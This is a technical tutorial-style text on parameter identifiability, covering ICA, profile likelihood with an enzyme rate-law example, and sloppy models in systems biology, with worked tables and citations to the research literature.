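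An equation with more restrictions than it needs is *overidentified*. If temperature also affects supply but not demand, the ratio of the responses to temperature must be −2 as well, and a different ratio would show that something in the model is wrong. Koopmans and Reiersøl (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, point out that restrictions that are only just sufficient can't be tested this way. Lewbel recommends comparing estimates that rest on different kinds of assumption, though matching estimates can still be wrong. For example, if rain and heat both keep shoppers at home, the two ratios could give the same wrong slope.

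### Measuring something else

Rainfall helped because it was a new variable. Similarly, in the two-pool model, measuring the second pool would determine all four rates.

More detailed data are not necessarily more informative. In the 1940s the economist Mordecai Ezekiel tried to identify an equation for investment by splitting total investment into four kinds, including housing and business equipment. Koopmans showed that the split alone was not enough, because the ambiguity would have remained if every kind of investment had depended on the same two income variables. The equations were identifiable because some kinds had explanatory variables of their own, such as conditions in the housing market. Koopmans added that separating out a single component, such as public works spending, would have been enough if the rest of the model did not influence it.

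### Independent component analysis

An assumption about the shape of a distribution can remove ambiguity, just as excluding a variable can. Independent component analysis, or ICA, tries to recover hidden sources from mixtures of them, such as the voices of several speakers from microphones that each pick up all of them. The basic model is x = As, where x contains the observed mixtures, s contains the independent sources and A is an unknown matrix. If the sources are normal (Gaussian), A has the same rotation ambiguity as factor analysis, but assuming that they are non-Gaussian removes it.

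Two independent sources that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability have four possible pairs of values, which form the corners of a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees moves the corners to (±1.41, 0) and (0, ±1.41). The new coordinates are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent, because whenever one is ±1.41 the other is 0. Only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees preserve independence, and these just swap the sources or change their signs. Two independent Gaussian sources of equal variance form a circular cloud, which looks the same after any rotation.

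Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain that sums of independent variables tend to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so one can estimate the sources by searching for the least Gaussian combinations of the data. The method works with at most one Gaussian source. It doesn't determine the order, sign or scale of the sources, but a convention can fix them. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, proves that the sources stay identifiable even with Gaussian measurement noise, provided that no source contains an independent Gaussian part.

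Non-Gaussianity is a relatively safe assumption because its effects are visible in the data. If the sources were Gaussian, their linear mixtures would be Gaussian too. But non-Gaussianity is not enough to identify the sources when the mixing is nonlinear, x = f(s) with f an arbitrary smooth, invertible function. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the reason to Georges Darmois's 1952 construction.

We can describe a person's height and weight by their height and the percentile of their weight among people of the same height. These two variables are independent, because the percentiles run evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, and together they determine the person's weight. We could equally use weight and the percentile of height among people of the same weight. The variables in each pair are independent and reproduce the data exactly, so we can't use independence to determine which pair, if either,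 contains the real sources. Assuming that the sources have a particular non-Gaussian distribution doesn't help, because stretching a variable's scale unevenly can give it any distribution.

One solution is to observe an additional variable, such as a class label, a time segment or an experimental condition. According to *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026), the sources' distributions must differ enough from one label or condition to another. Time series can also work, because requiring the sources to be independent at every time lag adds many more constraints. Even then, each source is identifiable only up to a nonlinear change of scale, and in the simplest models only its square can be recovered.

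The alternative is to restrict f. Manring and Huang (2026), in *Kinks vs. Smoothness*, assume that f is real analytic, which means that a power series describes it around every point, and that the sources' density has a kink, like the sharp peak of the Laplace distribution. Such a smooth function can't create or remove a kink, so the kinks show where the original axes were. (The theorem doesn't cover features learned from a neural network's activations when these outnumber the activations.)

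In their simulations with 15 sources, the average correlation between the true and recovered sources was 0.97 for Laplace sources and 0.51 for Gaussian ones, under one of the two mixing functions tested. When they cut off the tails of the Laplace distribution, the correlation fell to 0.48, although the theorem still applied. On a bounded range, smooth functions can approximate the excluded alternatives arbitrarily closely, so exact identifiability was of little practical use.

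### Choosing assumptions for the answer they give

Manring and Huang also trained ten models from different random starting points on the daily stock returns of 15 companies. When they assumed Laplace sources, the sources found by different models had an average correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.52 for Gaussian sources. This is evidence that the Laplace assumption gives a nearly unique answer. It is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, since it is hard to see how anyone would know beforehand that the hidden influences on stock prices have kinked densities.

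Koopmans and Reiersøl wrote in 1950 that "scientific honesty" requires a model to rest on prior knowledge, and possibly on simplicity, but "not on the desire for identifiability". Excluding rainfall from the demand equation can meet that standard, because people know something about how crops grow and how shoppers behave. When such knowledge is missing, Koopmans and Reiersøl note that researchers can still estimate the combinations of parameters that are identifiable without the extra assumption, though these are of "more limited usefulness".

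## Measuring what finite, noisy data leave open

Once a modeller has removed every exact ambiguity, perfect data would determine the remaining parameters, but real data may still leave some of them almost unconstrained. A standard example is the rate law for an enzyme,

v = Vmax·S/(K + S)

where S is the concentration of the substance that the enzyme converts and v is the speed of the reaction. Vmax is the speed that the reaction approaches at high concentrations, and K is the concentration at which it reaches half that speed. Perfect readings at two concentrations would determine both parameters. Suppose, however, that the true values are Vmax = 10 and K = 100, and that an experimenter measures v only at S = 1, 2 and 5:

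| S | v if Vmax = 10, K = 100 | v if Vmax = 20, K = 201 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0990 | 0.0990 | 0.0% |
| 2 | 0.1961 | 0.1970 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 0.4762 | 0.4854 | 1.9% |

If each reading has an error of about 5%, nobody could tell these two pairs of Vmax and K apart. When S is far below K, v is close to (Vmax/K)·S, so the readings determine the ratio Vmax/K much better than they determine Vmax or K alone.

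### Profile likelihood

To see which values of K are consistent with the data, the modeller fixes K, finds the Vmax that then fits best, and records how well it fits. Repeating this over a grid of K values gives the *profile likelihood* of K. In a model with more parameters, the modeller refits all the others at every grid point.

The table below does this for one reading at each concentration. For simplicity, the readings fall exactly on the true curve. The misfit is the sum of the squared errors, each measured as a difference of logarithms and divided by the noise level of 0.05.

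| K | Best Vmax | Vmax/K | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.122 | 15.6 |
| 20 | 2.20 | 0.110 | 3.9 |
| 50 | 5.13 | 0.103 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 200 | 19.7 | 0.099 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 0.098 | 0.26 |
| 1,000,000 | 97,400 | 0.097 | 0.33 |

An approximate 95% confidence interval contains every value whose misfit is within 3.84 of the minimum. For K, it starts at about 20 and has no upper end, because the misfit never rises above 0.33 however large K becomes. The interval for Vmax starts at about 2.2 and also has no upper end. Profiling the ratio Vmax/K instead gives an interval from 0.092 to 0.112.

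Statisticians were already using profiles to calculate confidence intervals when *Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models* (Raue, Kreutz and colleagues, 2009) proposed them as a test of identifiability. The algorithm starts at the best fit and moves one parameter in small steps, refitting the others after each step, until the misfit crosses the threshold or the algorithm reaches its step limit.

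### What the shape of a profile calls for

If the profile crosses the threshold on both sides, the interval is finite. K's profile crosses it on only one side, which is typical of practical non-identifiability, and more data would close the interval. Twelve readings at each concentration would multiply the misfits by twelve, raising the plateau from 0.33 to 3.9, barely enough to give K an upper limit. Adding a single reading at a well-chosen concentration is far more efficient. One at S = 100, also with 5% noise, would put K between about 80 and 129.

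If no such reading is possible, the modeller can simplify the model. As K and Vmax grow together, the rate law approaches the straight line v = rS, which has one parameter and fits these data almost as well. Wieland and colleagues describe a systematic version of this method. They choose which part of the model to simplify by checking in which direction the profile flattens and whether other parameters change along it. For example, if a reaction rate can fall towards zero without affecting the fit or the other parameters, the modeller can remove the reaction.

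A completely flat profile indicates structural non-identifiability, so the modeller needs a restriction, a rewritten model or a new kind of measurement. The refitted values show which parameters compensate for each other. In the model y = abx, for example, if the best-fitting slope is 6, the best b is always 6/a.

A flat profile can be hard to tell from a nearly flat one by eye. K's profile looks flat from 50 upwards, although K is structurally identifiable, so a symbolic test is also worth running. An algorithm that stops where the profile first crosses the threshold can also miss a distant solution, such as the swapped rates in the drug model.

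### Why local curvature misleads

The traditional shortcut uses the Fisher information matrix to approximate the misfit near the best fit by a parabola. The interval ends where the parabola crosses the threshold. This is exact for linear models, but a parabola cannot represent a plateau. In the enzyme example, the shortcut gives a 95% interval for K from −254 to 454. The negative values are impossible, and the data do not support the upper limit. If we apply the shortcut to the logarithm of K instead, the interval for K runs from 2.9 to 3,440. The profile interval starts at about 20 and has no upper limit on either scale.

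Raue and colleagues found the same problem in a model of cell signalling. When the hormone erythropoietin reaches certain cells, it activates a protein called STAT. Activated STAT molecules pair up, enter the nucleus and later return to the surrounding cytoplasm. The model has seven unknown parameters. The experimenters could measure only the activated STAT and the total STAT in the cytoplasm, both in arbitrary units. These are the results for the four reaction rates, converted from logarithms, with intervals meant to cover all seven parameters jointly with 68% confidence:

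| Rate | Best fit | Profile interval | Curvature interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2.0 | 1.3 to 3.2 | 1.4 to 3.0 |
| Pairing | 0.10 | unlimited both ways | 10⁻³³ to 10³¹ |
| Entry into the nucleus | 0.32 | 0.07 upwards | 0.07 to 1.4 |
| Return to the cytoplasm | 2.6 | 1.4 to 6.0 | 1.9 to 3.6 |

Anyone would notice that something was wrong with the curvature interval for the pairing rate. The interval for entry into the nucleus is more likely to mislead, because it looks like an ordinary estimate.

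The profiles of the pairing rate, the initial amount of STAT and the two measurement scales were all flat. As the initial amount changed, the other three changed in inverse proportion, which showed that the profiles were flat because the data did not fix the absolute concentration. For the rate of entry into the nucleus, Raue and colleagues looked at how the model's hidden quantities changed along the profile. The amounts of single activated molecules and pairs varied widely in opposite directions while the measured quantities hardly changed, so the researchers suggested measuring the proportion of pairs.

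They then tested this plan with hypothetical data, an initial concentration of 200 ± 20 nanomolar and a paired fraction of 0.90 ± 0.05 after 20 minutes. The four profiles that had been flat no longer were, and the rate of entry into the nucleus became practically identifiable. The pairing rate remained practically non-identifiable.

### How a prior can hide the problem

Bayesian methods combine the data with a *prior*, a probability distribution assigned to the parameters before anyone sees the data. Markov chain samplers then draw parameter values in proportion to their resulting probability. If the data don't place an upper limit on a parameter, the prior has to provide one.

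Suppose the enzyme example uses flat priors on the logarithms of K and Vmax, with K restricted to between 1 and 10,000. The central 95% posterior interval for K then ends at about 8,600. If the prior allows K up to a million instead, the interval ends at about 760,000. A paper could report either figure as a finite upper limit on K, although it comes almost entirely from the prior.

The prior can also pull the samples away from the best fit. In *Joining Forces of Bayesian and Frequentist Methodology*, Raue, Kreutz and colleagues (2012) studied a ten-parameter model of the erythropoietin receptor. Their profiles showed that four parameters were structurally non-identifiable and two practically non-identifiable. To make sampling possible, they restricted the parameters to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁵. One of the practically non-identifiable parameters had a best fit of about 0.016, but most of its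 samples were above 1, on the plateau of its profile. After they added more data, the samples gathered near the original best fit.

This can happen even when the sampler works correctly. The plateau covered several orders of magnitude, so the artificial prior gave it a lot of weight even though the fit there was worse. Raue and colleagues recommend using profiles to find and fix non-identifiable parameters before sampling. *Parameter Identifiability beyond the Fisher Information Approximation in Data-Driven Modeling* (Wang and Hao, 2026) gives a Bayesian definition that guards against the same problem. It requires the interval to be narrower than the prior's. It also requires the profile to fall away on both sides within the range the prior allows, and K would fail this condition.

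### Intervals for predictions

Often the modeller needs a prediction rather than a parameter. *Likelihood based observability analysis and confidence intervals for predictions of dynamic models* (Kreutz, Raue and Timmer, 2011) shows how to profile the prediction directly. For each candidate value of the prediction, the modeller finds the best-fitting parameters that produce it, and keeps the value if the misfit stays below the threshold. This gives an interval for the prediction even when some parameters have none.

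For the enzyme, the three original readings give these 95% intervals:

| Prediction | True value | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| v at S = 3 | 0.291 | 0.275 to 0.309 |
| v at S = 100 | 5.0 | 1.8 to 10.3 |
| Vmax | 10 | 2.2 upwards |

The prediction at S = 3 is precise because S = 3 is within the range of the existing readings. At S = 100 the interval is wide but finite, because even the straight line that the rate law approaches gives a finite value there.

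These intervals are for the true speed. A new reading would have its own noise, so Kreutz and colleagues also introduced a *validation profile* to judge whether a measurement agrees with the model. At S = 3, a reading with 5% noise should fall between about 0.26 and 0.33.

Prediction profiles can also help researchers choose experiments. Wieland and colleagues note that measurements where the prediction is uncertain constrain the parameters most, as the reading at S = 100 did for K. Measurements where the prediction is precise are better for testing the model. For example, a reading of 0.5 at S = 3 would cast doubt on the rate law or the experiment. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) proposes designing new experiments to minimise the width of the 95% profile interval.

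### A workable order of checks

The guide by Preston and colleagues starts with structural identifiability and then ranks the practical checks roughly by computing time. The Fisher information matrix is usually the fastest to compute, and its small eigenvalues indicate poorly determined combinations of parameters. Profiles take longer, and samplers may need 10,000 or more runs of the model.

Preston and colleagues consider the Fisher approximation often adequate, but Wieland and colleagues call it misleading for typical models in systems biology. The STAT results support using it only for a first look. It would have flagged the pairing rate, but someone who stopped there would not have learned that the data set no upper limit on entry into the nucleus.

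Preston and colleagues also recommend choosing parameter values, simulating data with realistic noise and sampling times, and trying to recover the values. This simple check tests the fitting software as well as the model. Testing near the fitted values may be enough for a single dataset, but a program that will fit many future datasets needs testing across the whole plausible range of parameter values.

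None of these checks shows that the model is right. If it is wrong, the fitted parameters are a compromise, and a narrow interval may exclude the true physical value. Preston and colleagues therefore also advise testing predictions against data not used for fitting.

### Disagreements over the definition

Wieland and colleagues require a finite confidence interval, so whether a parameter counts as identifiable depends on the confidence level. With ten readings at each concentration, the plateau in K's profile would be at about 3.3. That is above the 90% threshold of 2.71 but below the 95% threshold of 3.84, so of these two conventional levels, K would be identifiable only at 90%. Heinrich, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2025), in an update of the review by Wieland and colleagues, acknowledge that critics find this arbitrary. They still defend the definition as the only one that gives a clear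 criterion and takes the actual data into account.

One alternative is to grade parameters by how uncertain they are. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026) proposes an index that is low when a parameter's interval is narrow, but warns that a low value does not rule out structural non-identifiability or strong correlations between parameters.

Wang and Hao instead ask whether small changes in the data produce only small changes in the estimate. By that standard, K is identifiable from the original three readings, although a combined change of 0.1% in the readings can move its estimate by nearly 4%. Their definition is local, so it is useful for judging an estimate's stability, but someone who needs to know whether K could be 10,000 should use the profile. A study that calls a parameter "practically identifiable" should therefore give the definition it uses, the confidence level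 and the interval.

### The cost of profiling large models

Profiling took Raue and colleagues about 54 seconds per parameter on a 1 GHz processor in 2009, or about six minutes for the whole STAT model. In a separate test on chains of reactions with up to 20 parameters, they found that doubling the number of parameters roughly tripled the total time. Modellers can save time by profiling parameters in parallel on several computers, or by profiling only the parameters that matter for their question.

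Each refit becomes harder as models grow, and Wang and Hao consider profiling often infeasible for high-dimensional biological systems. If part of the model is a neural network, every step along the profile also requires refitting the network's weights, as *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations* (2025) describes. A refit that stops too early overstates the misfit, which can make the interval too narrow. The threshold is based on a large-sample approximation, so it can also be unreliable when the model has many parameters relative to the data.

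Faster methods exist, but Heinrich and colleagues report that the approximations these use typically produce intervals that are too narrow. Wang and Hao's method improves on the Fisher matrix by including curvature the matrix omits. In a model of HIV infection, this changed some uncertainties more than tenfold. But the method still approximates the misfit by a parabola. In the enzyme example, the best fit is perfect, so the extra term is zero and the false upper limit on K remains. Heinrich and colleagues conclude that no existing method is both fast and reliable, and that the field lacks a shared collection of real models and datasets for comparing new methods.

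## Predicting well with poorly known parameters: sloppiness in systems biology

The three enzyme readings set no upper limit on K, yet they were enough to predict the reaction speed at a nearby concentration to within about 6%. Large biological models often behave the same way. After a fit, every rate constant may be uncertain by a factor of 50 or more, while the model still predicts precisely how a cell will respond to a new treatment. In 2003 the physicists Kevin Brown and James Sethna called such models *sloppy*. Modellers have since argued about whether sloppiness comes from the models or from the experiments, and whether it makes the parameters impossible to estimate.

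### Stiff and sloppy directions

A least-squares fit chooses the parameters that minimise the sum of squared differences between predictions and readings. To see how well the readings determine the parameters, start at the best fit and calculate how fast each prediction changes with each parameter. These derivatives form the *sensitivity matrix* J, which has one row per reading and one column per parameter. A small change δ in the parameters changes the predictions by Jδ. If the fit was perfect, the sum of squared errors therefore rises from zero to

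|Jδ|² = δᵀ(JᵀJ)δ

A step of length s along an eigenvector of JᵀJ with eigenvalue λ raises the sum by λs². If each reading has noise with standard deviation σ, the standard error in that direction is about σ/√λ. Directions with large eigenvalues are *stiff*, and directions with small ones are *sloppy*. (Dividing JᵀJ by σ² gives the Fisher information matrix.)

Take y = exp(−at) + exp(−bt), with a = 1, b = 1.2 and readings at three times:

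| t | y | Change in y per unit of a | Change in y per unit of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.155 | −0.303 | −0.274 |
| 1 | 0.669 | −0.368 | −0.301 |
| 2 | 0.226 | −0.271 | −0.181 |

The last two columns are almost proportional, so a rise in a can largely cancel a fall in b. They give this matrix JᵀJ:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.3006 | 0.2431 |
| b | 0.2431 | 0.1989 |

Its eigenvalues are about 0.498 and 0.0014. The large one belongs to the weighted sum 0.78a + 0.63b, and the small one to 0.63a − 0.78b, which is roughly the difference between the rates. With noise of 0.01 per reading, the weighted sum has a standard error of 0.014 and the difference has one of 0.27, which is 19 times as large. Two steps of equal length from the true values show the contrast:

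| t | True rates (1 and 1.2) | Both rates 1.095 | Rates 1.1 and 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.155 | 1.157 | 1.099 |
| 1 | 0.669 | 0.669 | 0.605 |
| 2 | 0.226 | 0.224 | 0.185 |

Making the rates equal changes the predictions by much less than the noise, while raising both by 0.1 changes them by several times the noise.

The eigenvalues also depend on the units of the parameters, although the predictions do not, as Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015) point out in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*. If we measured the poorly determined combination in units 19 times larger, both eigenvalues would be about 0.498 and the example would not look sloppy. Most studies therefore use the logarithms of the parameters, so that the eigenvalues reflect relative changes and do not depend on whether a rate is per second or per hour.

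### Seventeen models from the literature

In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (2007), Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues tested 17 published models to see how common sloppiness is. Each model is a system of differential equations, and the number of parameters ranges from about ten to more than two hundred. Four models describe cell division, four describe circadian clocks, five describe how cells respond to growth factors and other signals, and four cover gene regulation and metabolism.

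The researchers ran each model with its published parameter values and treated the resulting curves as perfect data. They included every molecular species and, where feasible, every condition in the original paper. They then measured how fast the model's curves moved away from these data as the logarithms of the parameters changed, which gives a matrix like JᵀJ.

In all but one model, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest. The region of well-fitting parameters was therefore over a thousand times longer in its sloppiest direction than in its stiffest. The eigenvalues were roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, with no gap separating important combinations from unimportant ones. Most directions also mixed many parameters, so a modeller could not simply delete the sloppy parameters.

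Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated how precisely a fit could determine the parameters with 100 data points per parameter, each with a 10% error. For most of the models, many parameters still had a 95% interval whose upper end was more than twice its lower end.

To study predictions, they used a model of how rat cells respond to two growth factors, EGF and NGF. Brown and others had fitted its 48 parameters to 68 data points from 14 experiments, and every parameter's 95% interval spanned more than a factor of 50. The researchers asked how active a protein called ERK would become if EGF stimulated the cells while a drug blocked one branch of the network. The predictions stayed within a narrow band across all the parameter values that fitted the data.

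Measuring the parameters individually would have been much less efficient. To get a similarly precise prediction, experimenters would have to measure each of the 24 relevant parameters to within 25%. For about 18 of them, knowing that one parameter only to within a factor of 1,000 could make the prediction useless, even if the others were measured to within 25%. A fit allows errors in different parameters as long as they compensate for each other, but errors in separate measurements generally don't.

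This comparison shows how precise the predictions were, but not whether they were right. The evidence that they were right comes from experiments by Brown and his colleagues, which had confirmed some of the model's other predictions.

Sloppiness can also explain results that look like biological design. One of the 17 models describes the genes that divide a fly embryo into segments. About one in 200 random choices of its 48 parameters produced the right pattern. If each parameter mattered separately, a random value would have to be acceptable about 90% of the time, which suggests a remarkably robust network. In *Sloppiness, robustness and evolvability in systems biology*, Daniels, Chen and colleagues (2008) point out that if only five combinations of parameters matter, each needs to be acceptable only 35% of the time. In their view, this insensitivity is a normal mathematical property of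 reaction networks and need not have evolved.

### Predictions as a long, thin surface

Because eigenvalues depend on how we parameterize the model, Transtrum and colleagues also describe sloppiness geometrically. In the two-exponential example, each pair of non-negative rates gives predictions at t = 0.5, 1 and 2, which we can plot as a point in three-dimensional space. The points for all such pairs form a curved surface, which stays the same whatever units we use for the rates.

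The surface runs from (2, 2, 2), where both rates are zero, to (0, 0, 0), where both are infinite, a straight-line distance of about 3.5. Along one long edge the two rates are equal, and along the other, one rate is either zero or infinite. Where y(1) = 0.669, the surface is only about 0.4 wide, and the point for a = 1 and b = 1.2 lies within 0.003 of the equal-rates edge.

With more parameters, the surface has more dimensions, and each is typically narrower than the one before by a roughly constant factor. Transtrum and colleagues call this shape a *hyperribbon* and explain it using the theory of interpolation. Fixing a smooth curve's values at a few time points leaves little room for it to vary in between, and each additional fixed point leaves less.

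The widths test identifiability better than the eigenvalues alone. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) explain in *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems* that a small eigenvalue may just reflect a poor choice of units, in which case a large enough change in the parameters will affect the predictions. If the surface is much narrower than the noise in some direction, a combination of parameters can go to zero or infinity without any visible effect. For parameters on a logarithmic scale, the square roots of the eigenvalues are usually close to the widths.

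### Removing parameters at the edge of the surface

The edges are also useful for simplifying a model. If a point is closer to an edge than the noise can resolve, the modeller can replace the full model with the simpler one that applies on the edge. The *manifold boundary approximation method* does this for one combination of parameters at a time:

1. Find the sloppiest direction at the current best fit. In the example, this is 0.63a − 0.78b.
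2. Follow that direction along a *geodesic*, the equivalent of a straight line on a curved surface, until the smallest eigenvalue falls to zero. Here this happens at a = b, where the two columns of J become identical.
3. Write the limit into the equations. With equal rates, the model becomes y = 2·exp(−rt).
4. Fit the simpler model to the predictions of the original. The best r is about 1.095.

The result has one parameter instead of two and matches the three original predictions to within 0.003. The modeller can repeat the steps until no sloppy combinations remain.

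In large models, the sloppiest direction usually mixes many parameters at first, but near the edge it often involves only a few, so the modeller can recognise the limit. In the 48-parameter growth-factor model, one geodesic led to a limit in which a reaction's maximum rate (Vmax) and its Michaelis constant (K) both became infinite while their ratio stayed finite, which turned the enzyme's rate law into a straight line.

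Repeating the procedure reduced that model from 48 parameters and 29 differential equations to 12 parameters and 6 equations. The reduced model fits the same data, makes the same predictions and is not sloppy. Its parameters can also be interpreted in terms of the original ones. For example, one is the product of four original parameters divided by the product of three others.

*Bridging Mechanistic and Phenomenological Models of Complex Biological Systems* emphasises that the modeller has to decide at the start which behaviours the reduced model should preserve. For example, the one-exponential model underestimates y by about a third at t = 10. The true value there is only about 0.00005, but the error would matter to someone studying the last traces of a substance. The method also explores the surface near only one of its corners, so it may miss other simplifications.

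Calculating a geodesic requires solving another set of differential equations, but the geodesic is not always needed. *Why the Swing Parameters Are Sloppy* (2026) shows that for some parameters in power-grid models, the separation between fast and slow behaviour is enough to locate the edges and derive the reduced model.

### Sloppy models can be identifiable

Sloppy models can have identifiable parameters, although some modellers took sloppiness to mean that they could not estimate theirs. In *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (2014), Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto tested six sloppy models, including the 48-parameter one, and found that all the parameters were at least locally structurally identifiable.

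A model can also be practically identifiable while remaining sloppy. In a 14-step reaction pathway with 16 parameters, Chis and colleagues simulated experiments designed to make the estimates precise. The model stayed sloppy, but the average confidence interval fell to 4.7% and the widest to 10.5%.

Sloppiness depends on the ratio of the eigenvalues, whereas the precision of the estimates depends on the size of the eigenvalues. If we take each reading in the two-exponential example 100 times, both eigenvalues become 100 times larger. Their ratio remains about 364, but the standard error of a falls from 0.17 to 0.017.

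Trying to minimise sloppiness can therefore lead to worse experiments. For a network of six genes, Chis and colleagues compared two sets of experiments with the same maximum budget:

| Goal of the design | Smallest eigenvalue ÷ largest | Average interval | Widest interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least sloppiness | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 22.8% | 80.5% |
| Largest possible smallest eigenvalue | 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 16.9% | 57.8% |

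The second design left the model more sloppy but gave better estimates.

The results of Chis and colleagues are largely compatible with the 2007 study, although the paper presents them as contradicting it. Gutenkunst and colleagues claimed that fits would *often* leave many parameters poorly determined, and acknowledged that experiments designed to isolate each parameter would remove the sloppiness. The criticism applies better to later authors who cited sloppiness as a reason not to investigate why their parameters were uncertain.

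### How the choice of measurements creates sloppiness

Gutenkunst and colleagues suspected that sloppiness comes from redundancy, with many combinations of parameters having similar effects. To check whether large differences between reaction speeds could be the cause instead, they set every rate constant and concentration in the growth-factor model to one. The eigenvalues still spanned about five orders of magnitude.

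Tönsing, Timmer and Kreutz (2014), in *Cause and Cure of Sloppiness in Ordinary Differential Equation Models*, traced much of the sloppiness to the measurements. They filled sensitivity matrices for 30 parameters with random numbers, then gradually added patterns that real experiments produce. With 100 independent readings, the eigenvalues spanned about one order of magnitude. When neighbouring readings were made similar, as in a densely sampled time course, the eigenvalues spanned up to four orders of magnitude.

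When they used several such time courses and made most readings insensitive to most parameters, the eigenvalues spanned about six orders of magnitude and were almost evenly spaced. This spectrum resembles the published ones, even though the matrices contained no information about any particular biological system. The 2007 study had used continuous time courses, which amount to extremely dense sampling.

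Tönsing and colleagues narrowed the range of the eigenvalues by choosing the measurements more carefully. They used the same six-gene network as Chis and colleagues, which has 29 unknown parameters, and listed 53,040 possible readings, covering 12 substances at ten time points under 442 combinations of interventions. A search algorithm found 54 readings for which the eigenvalues spanned only 1.74 orders of magnitude, compared with about three orders of magnitude for 1,000 readings chosen at random.

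This shows that the same model can be sloppy under one set of measurements and not under another. It is less convincing as a practical recipe, because the calculation used the true parameter values, which an experimenter would not know. It also gave every reading the same overall sensitivity, which assumes that experimenters can repeat weak measurements until they are precise enough. Tönsing and colleagues themselves say that identifying the parameters does not require such elaborate interventions.

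### Can chosen experiments determine every parameter?

Combining different kinds of experiment can be far more informative than repeating the same one. If an experimenter can take three more readings in the two-exponential example, repeating the original readings would lower the standard error of a from 0.17 to 0.12. Blocking the second process, so that y = exp(−at), and measuring at the same three times would lower it to 0.018, and would lower the standard error of b from 0.21 to about 0.03.

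Apgar, Witmer and colleagues (2010), in *Sloppy Models, Parameter Uncertainty, and the Role of Experimental Design*, applied this idea to the 48-parameter growth-factor model. They simulated 164,500 experiments with different doses of EGF and NGF and up to three proteins raised or lowered 100-fold. The best single experiment determined 29 of the 48 directions to within 10%. When they repeatedly added whichever experiment determined the most new directions, five experiments were enough to determine all 48 parameters to within 10%. Even 20 experiments were not enough when they were chosen at random or for being the best individually.

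In a 2011 comment on the paper, Chachra, Transtrum and Sethna argued that part of the improvement came from a much larger effective number of data points. Hagen, Apgar and colleagues maintained in *Reply to Comment on "Sloppy models, parameter uncertainty"* (2011) that the parameters are "in principle knowable" and that the uncertainty depends on which experiments researchers choose.

A more serious objection is that the calculation assumes the model is exactly right. In the two-exponential example, suppose the block leaves a tenth of the second process running, so the extra readings are exp(−t) + 0.1·exp(−1.2t). An experimenter who doesn't know this will estimate the rates as about 0.91 and 1.32 instead of 1 and 1.2. Both errors are about four or five times the calculated standard error.

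White and colleagues tested whether this happens in the growth-factor model. They made a more detailed version with 70 parameters, replacing each Michaelis–Menten approximation with the enzyme reactions it summarises. They chose parameter values that should have made the approximation accurate to within 10% for every reaction. They then simulated the five experiments with the detailed model and fitted the 48-parameter model to the results.

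With about 7,000 data points, a good fit would have had a misfit of about 7,000, but the best fits never got below 96,000. Allowing for this extra error raised the parameter uncertainties from 10% to about 40%, still a large improvement on the original fit. But the uncertainty in each prediction grew by the same factor and covered almost the whole range of possible outcomes. The original experiments had allowed useful predictions even though they left the parameters much more uncertain.

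This happened because the five experiments made previously negligible details important. About 60 combinations of the detailed model's parameters had effects larger than the noise, so a model with 48 parameters could not reproduce the data. White and colleagues used a simulation instead of real cells, but they also reported a loss of predictive power in a model of DNA repair, for which they used data from real radiation experiments.

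The chosen experiments are still useful to researchers who want to know which mechanisms the model is missing, because they can learn more from a bad fit to the results than from a good fit to the original data. White and colleagues recommend comparing models with different levels of detail instead of trying to estimate every parameter in a single model.

Someone who mainly wants predictions can instead choose experiments that make those predictions more precise. *Trajectory-oriented Bayesian experiment design versus Fisher A-optimal design* compared such a method with one based on the Fisher information matrix, using a 12-parameter model of transport within cells. The prediction-based method reduced uncertainty more, in both the predictions and the parameters. However, the data came from the model itself, so the comparison did not test what happens when the model is wrong.

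### Which predictions survive

A prediction can be precise despite sloppy parameters if it depends on the same stiff combinations as the data. In the two-exponential example, the predicted value of y at t = 1.5 is 0.388, with a standard error of 0.008. If someone blocks the second process, the prediction becomes exp(−1.5a), which is 0.223 with a standard error of 0.057. The relative uncertainty rises from 2% to 26% because the errors in a and b no longer cancel.

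Predictions between existing measurements, or under similar conditions, are therefore the most likely to be well constrained despite the poorly known parameters. Predictions about interventions on a single component, or far outside the measured range, are less likely to be, but some are. For example, the original 14 experiments tightly constrained the ERK prediction, even though it involved blocking a whole branch of the network. The only way to know whether a particular prediction is well constrained is to calculate its uncertainty.

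Modellers also cannot safely assume that a sloppy parameter can take any value. Chis and colleagues varied one such parameter in a model of ethanol production while keeping the others fixed. The predicted amounts of yeast and sugar hardly changed, but the predicted amount of ethanol near the end of the experiment did change. Adjusting a second parameter could have cancelled this effect, so a modeller who combines parameter values from different published fits can lose the compensation that made each fit work.

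A modeller can calculate the uncertainty of a prediction either by profiling the prediction or by running the model with many parameter sets that fit the data. In *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models*, Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues (2007) warn against approximating the misfit by a parabola in these calculations, because the approximation is worst in the sloppy directions. In the two-exponential example, it misses the equally good fit with the two rates swapped.

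For one prediction of the growth-factor model, the approximation greatly overstated the uncertainty. Its range for the activity of a protein called Mek after eight minutes included three-quarters of full activity, but the range from the sampled parameter sets did not. Measuring that level in an experiment would therefore have been evidence that something in the model was wrong.

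## Bounding a quantity that the data do not fix

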